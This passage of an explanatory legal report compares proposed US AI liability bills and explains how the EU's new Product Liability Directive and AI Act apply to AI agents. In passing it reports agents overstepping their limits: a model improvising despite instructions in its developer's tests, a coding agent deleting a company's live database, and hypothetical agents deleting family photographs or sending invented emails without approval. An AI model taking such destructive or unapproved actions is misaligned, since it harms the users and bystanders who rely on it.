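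In *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, Kahn (2026) warns that strict liability might not work and could restrict open-source AI. It might also push developers into their customers' businesses. A developer that has to pay for every landlord's mistake may prefer to sell its own building software, where it can control the permissions.

Strict liability could also discourage frank disclosure. In the earlier example of ten accidents costing $1 million each, victims sued over two if the developer's card was vague and six if it was frank. If every victim who sued won, the developer would pay $2 million with the vague card and $6 million with the frank one. Because the frank card would no longer work as a defence, it would have to prevent more than two-thirds of the accidents to save the developer money, compared with a third under the earlier assumptions.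 A strict liability law would therefore work better alongside a duty to report accidents, so that victims could find out who had harmed them without the developer's help.

### The four proposals compared

| Proposal | Who is liable | What disclosure earns the developer | Who bears the remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | The professional, if careless; the developer, if reckless | Immunity from warning and design claims over covered errors | The professional or the victim |
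| AI LEAD Act | Mainly the developer; the deployer for intentional misuse or major changes | A defence to the failure-to-warn claim | The deployer, if the developer cannot pay |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | The developer and the operator, for hacking | Little, and it may prove knowledge | The victim, if neither company meets the test for liability |
| CLAIM Act (draft) | The developer, even if careful | Probably no defence | The victim, if the developer cannot pay |

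None of these proposals looked close to becoming law in early December 2026, and there were no reports that either chamber had passed one. Senate leaders sent the RISE Act to the Commerce Committee in June 2025, and the bill's start date, 1 December 2025, has passed. The AI LEAD Act went to the Judiciary Committee, and PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* page still listed it as introduced in August 2026.

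Sources differ on whether the hacking bill had been introduced. Roll Call reported that Hawley had announced plans to introduce it, while Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, wrote that the senators had already introduced it. Trahan released her proposal as a draft. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes another draft of nearly 300 pages, in which the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn proposed negligence, strict liability and warranty claims against developers.

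This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then will lapse. Supporters would have to reintroduce it, and could then correct the RISE Act's start date and the AI LEAD Act's omission of companies.

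## European law: a warning does not make a defective product safe

Congress is still debating whether developers should pay for accidents that happen despite reasonable care, but the European Union has already decided that they should, at least for some kinds of harm. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for defective products however careful they were. The directive explicitly covers software and AI systems, and it leaves developers little room to avoid liability by giving a warning.

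### When the new rules start

A directive is an EU law that each member state has to write into its own national law. This one replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", which would have left a product launched that day under neither the old rules nor the new ones. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) fixed this in May by changing the date to 8 December.

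Many governments will miss the deadline. In September, Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), three lawyers at Reed Smith, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into national law. Twelve other states had drafts, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany has since passed its law and published it on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). Austria still had only a ministry's draft on 4 December. Until a state passes its law, an injured person there may have to rely on the old law, because a directive generally binds governments and not private companies.

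The old rules also continue to cover older products. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so the old rules would normally govern an accident with that model. But Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update after the deadline may bring an older product under the new rules. Unless other safety rules set a different threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee, and changes or increases the danger. A coding tool that gained the ability to make payments might well qualify, but a routine bug fix would not.

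### The safety people are entitled to expect

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's labelling and instructions, its design, its foreseeable uses, its ability to learn after release, the other products people will connect it to and the needs of its intended users. A system card is therefore one of many factors a court must consider.

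Recital 31, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the directive's articles, goes further, stating that warnings "cannot be considered sufficient to make an otherwise defective product safe" and that a maker cannot avoid liability just by listing every conceivable side effect. Recitals guide judges without binding them as articles do, but a developer would find this one hard to argue against. Most American courts take a similar view of warnings, but they usually expect the plaintiff to show a reasonable alternative design, which the directive does not require.

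The word "otherwise" leaves warnings some role in deciding whether a product is defective. A chainsaw has to cut, so one with good guards and clear instructions may offer all the safety the public can expect. A developer could make the same argument about an agent if users can easily prevent its deletions by following a simple instruction. That argument would be much weaker for Opus 4.6 when it operates a computer screen, because instructions did not reliably stop it from improvising in Anthropic's own tests.

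A product must be as safe as the public at large is entitled to expect, regardless of what a particular buyer knew. The developer therefore could not defeat the poisoned tenant's claim by proving that her landlord had read the system card. People may also be entitled to more safety than they have learned to expect, so agents' bad reputation would help a developer less than it would under California's consumer-expectations test. But a court has to consider the group of users for whom the maker intended the product, so it may judge an agent sold only to engineers differently from one sold to hobbyists.

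Foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable. The recital's example is a machine operator whose concentration lapses. Leslie Uloth's accident with the refuse truck fits this example, and a developer that relies on someone to check an agent's every action has to allow for similar lapses.

Under another recital, a maker who designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The recital is mainly about products that learn after release, which most current models do only when the developer updates them. But it is based on the expectation that makers will design software to prevent hazardous behaviour, and over-eagerness is hazardous whether the model acquired it before or after release.

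However, a court may not find a product defective solely because a safer one exists or came out later. This helps developers, since the lower rate of reckless actions in Opus 4.8 would not by itself prove that Opus 4.6 was defective. No court has yet applied these rules to an AI agent. Nicolas (2026) observes in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that judges will have to work out when a software error justifies compensation.

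### A careless deployer does not reduce what the developer owes

The European Union directive treats software developers, including providers of AI systems, as manufacturers. A language model that an integrator builds into its software probably counts as a component, since components can be intangible. The integrator is then liable for defects in the finished product, including defects in the model. The developer is also liable if a defect in its model made the whole product defective. If both are liable, the tenant could recover her full loss from either company. The developer has a defence if the defect came from the integrator's design or instructions, for example if the integrator told it to supply a version that never requested approval.

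A company that puts its own name on somebody else's agent also counts as a manufacturer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts this with JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes, though the directive would not cover purely financial losses. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, as most leading developers are, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. Free, open-source software is exempt when its makers supply it outside commercial activity, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

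The landlord is normally just a user under these rules. He becomes a manufacturer if, for instance, he substantially modifies the agent outside its maker's control and then puts it into service. The tenant could still sue him for negligence under national law.

But his negligence would not reduce the developer's liability to her. Under Article 13, a maker's liability stays the same when a defective product and a third party's conduct together cause the damage. Suppose the tenant's injury costs her €1 million, and the landlord was 60% to blame because he had read the warning and ignored it. If the model was defective, the developer still owes the tenant the full €1 million. It can then try to recover €600,000 from the landlord if national law allows, and the warning would be good evidence in that dispute. If the landlord is bankrupt, the developer, rather than the tenant, bears his share of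 the loss.

Under this rule, Tesla would have owed the victims in the Autopilot case all of their compensatory damages instead of a third, if the court had found the car defective.

However, a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was careless. A warning therefore helps a developer most against a customer who ignored it and was hurt as a result, and hardly at all against a bystander.

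### Updates and the state of knowledge

The maker of a kettle can avoid liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the kettle went on sale. A software maker loses this defence if the defect comes from an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, while the software is within its control. The ability to send updates is enough for control. A developer that hosts its own model could hardly deny having control, so if an update in March made the model more likely to delete files, the developer could not defend itself by showing that the January version handled files safely.

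Warning customers about a flaw without fixing it would not restore the defence. The directive does not require anyone to supply updates, but a developer that withholds a necessary one is liable for the resulting harm. A customer who neglects to install a safety update may lose some or all of the compensation. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product's release, or after 25 years if a personal injury is slow to appear. A substantial modification restarts the ten-year period.

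A developer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, regardless of what the company itself knew. A developer that has reported a behaviour in its own system card cannot claim that nobody could have discovered it. Nor can a developer rely on having avoided testing, because a competitor's card may show that the behaviour was discoverable. In their suits against OpenAI, Bonta and LASST have to prove what the company knew, but a European claimant facing this defence would not have to.

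The defence also applies only if nobody could have found the defect. It would not cover a known fault, even one that nobody knew how to fix. When the court considers how much safety people are entitled to expect, a developer could still argue that nobody knows how to train a model that never exceeds its instructions. Some countries restrict the defence further, and Finland will continue to exclude it entirely, according to Lanphear and colleagues.

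### Evidence and proof

The injured person has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. That would be very difficult for a tenant who knows only that the ventilation stopped. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results or logs. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets, but it can require the developer to compile material into an understandable form. Lanphear and colleagues expect this to be a significant change in countries where parties have had little access to each other's documents before trial.

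The court presumes that the product was defective in three situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.
- The product obviously malfunctions in foreseeable use, like a glass bottle that explodes.

Once a defect is established, the court also presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant has to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. She does not have to explain how the AI works. A system card reporting that the model disabled equipment in tests would help her considerably. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

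German companies dislike these rules. heise online's *Update for liability law* reports that two engineering associations fear having to reveal source code, and that the German Bar Association thinks the rules effectively reverse the burden of proof. The Bar Association's view goes a little too far, since the claimant still has to show that a defect is likely. But a developer that cannot explain why its model did something may have trouble proving that the cause was not a defect. Finland and Sweden have proposed dropping the word "excessive" from their versions, which would make the presumption easier to obtain. The directive generally forbids states to adopt stricter or more lenient rules, so courts may have to decide whether the two countries can make this change.

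### A consumer can claim, but a firm like PocketOS cannot

Suppose a retired teacher in Hamburg buys a newly released agent in January 2027 and asks it to sort 20 years of family photographs. The agent deletes them, and she pays a recovery firm €1,800 to restore them. She can claim this cost because the directive covers the destruction of data that people do not use professionally. She does not have to prove carelessness, and deleting photographs when told to sort them is probably an obvious enough malfunction for the court to presume a defect.

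The setup screen had warned her that the agent might delete files and advised her to make a backup. The warning would not make the agent safe, but the court might find her partly at fault for ignoring it. If the court assigned her a quarter of the fault, she would receive €1,350. If she could have restored the files from a backup for free, she would have suffered no financial loss and so could not claim the cost of recovery. If nobody could recover the photographs, German law would determine whether she could get anything for their sentimental value.

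The company could not rely on a liability cap in its terms, because the directive bars contracts and national laws from limiting what it owes an injured person. Januschewsky notes that the reform also ends the rule that claimants bear the first €500 of property damage themselves.

If a coding agent deleted a European company's live database, as happened to PocketOS, the company would face three obstacles under the directive. Only natural persons can be victims, so the company could not claim for its own losses. The directive does not cover the loss of data used professionally. Most of the damage would be purely financial, which does not trigger liability. A sole trader is a natural person but would still have lost professional data. A tourist who found no record of a car booking would be a natural person with a private loss, but would have lost only money and time.

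The exclusion for professional data is stricter than the one for physical property. If the teacher had also used some of the photographs in freelance work, she could not claim for those, whereas she could claim for a laptop the agent ruined even if she used it partly for work. The directive excludes mixed-use data for a practical reason, to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits, but the exclusion will seem arbitrary to people who keep their personal and work files together.

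Companies can still sue one another under national contract and negligence law, where liability caps and warnings keep much of their importance. An integrator that has compensated a consumer may also try to recover the money from the developer. The directive explicitly allows an integrator to agree not to seek this money from a small software company, though the injured person can still sue both.

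The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove in negligence cases, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps this left, including how to assign responsibility along a chain of companies. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers are divided over bringing such rules back. A Green MEP remarked that when a phone charger explodes in your house, "we never call it innovative". The new directive already covers exploding chargers, so the remark supports that directive more than it supports a further law.

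### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, a separate regulation from 2024, makes some disclosure compulsory. Since August 2025, Article 53 has required providers of new general-purpose models to give integrators documentation that enables them to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. It must cover, among other things, the model's intended tasks, its acceptable uses and how to integrate it. Many open-source models are exempt. A known tendency to ignore instructions is surely a limitation, so leaving it out would be risky, but the list of required contents does not mention failure rates. Providers owe this duty to integrators, so the landlord would not receive the documentation directly.

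Deployers benefit more when an AI system is "high-risk", a category that includes software for screening job applicants and judging creditworthiness. The provider must then supply instructions that describe known and foreseeable risks and explain how people should oversee the system. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor its operation. If the deployer has reason to think that following the instructions could still be dangerous, it must tell the provider and suspend use. An ordinary coding or email agent would usually fall outside the high-risk category.

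The 2024 text set August 2026 as the start date for most of these high-risk duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, so deployers need to check which date is in force.

Complying with the AI Act does not protect a developer from a product liability claim. The European Union directive offers a defence only if the legal requirements caused the defect, and a duty to document a model's limitations does not force anyone to build a dangerous model. Breaking the Act could weaken the developer's position, because the directive presumes that a product is defective if it breaches mandatory safety rules. The directive gives the example of a product that lacks legally required logging. Incomplete documentation for an integrator is less certain to count, since a court would have to decide that the duty to provide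 it was a product safety requirement meant to prevent the victim's injury. A deployer that ignored the developer's instructions would mainly risk negligence claims under national law.

### Google's AI summaries

A German court has also rejected the argument that users should check an AI's output for themselves. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, had linked two Munich publishing companies to scams and subscription traps. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that the system had confused them with other companies. The Munich Regional Court I ordered Google to stop repeating the claims. The judgment, case 26 O 869/26, dates from 28 May 2026 (Vetrugno, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*), although DPA's *German court finds Google liable for false AI answers in landmark case* (2026) reported it as new on 12 June.

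Google argued that users could check the summaries and generally knew not to trust AI blindly. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court replied that the summaries were "above all an expression of Google's business activities". The security association ASIS reports that a disclaimer telling users to verify the information did not protect Google either. The reasoning makes sense from the publishers' side, because they were third parties, and a reminder to check the facts does little for a company if the people reading about it don't check.

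The ruling is a preliminary injunction, and Google has said it will appeal. It also does not concern the new directive, which does not treat information as a product or compensate for a damaged reputation. The exclusion of information could matter to the tenant who relied on a false email about her boiler. The developer might argue that information harmed her, while she would reply that the defect lay in software that invents messages and sends them without approval. The tenant poisoned by exhaust fumes would not face this argument.

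Schneier wants businesses to answer for their AI agents as they would for human employees. On that view, the landlord would be responsible for the false email whether or not he had read the system card. In the Munich case, Google was both developer and deployer, so the court did not have to decide how a developer and a separate deployer should share the liability.
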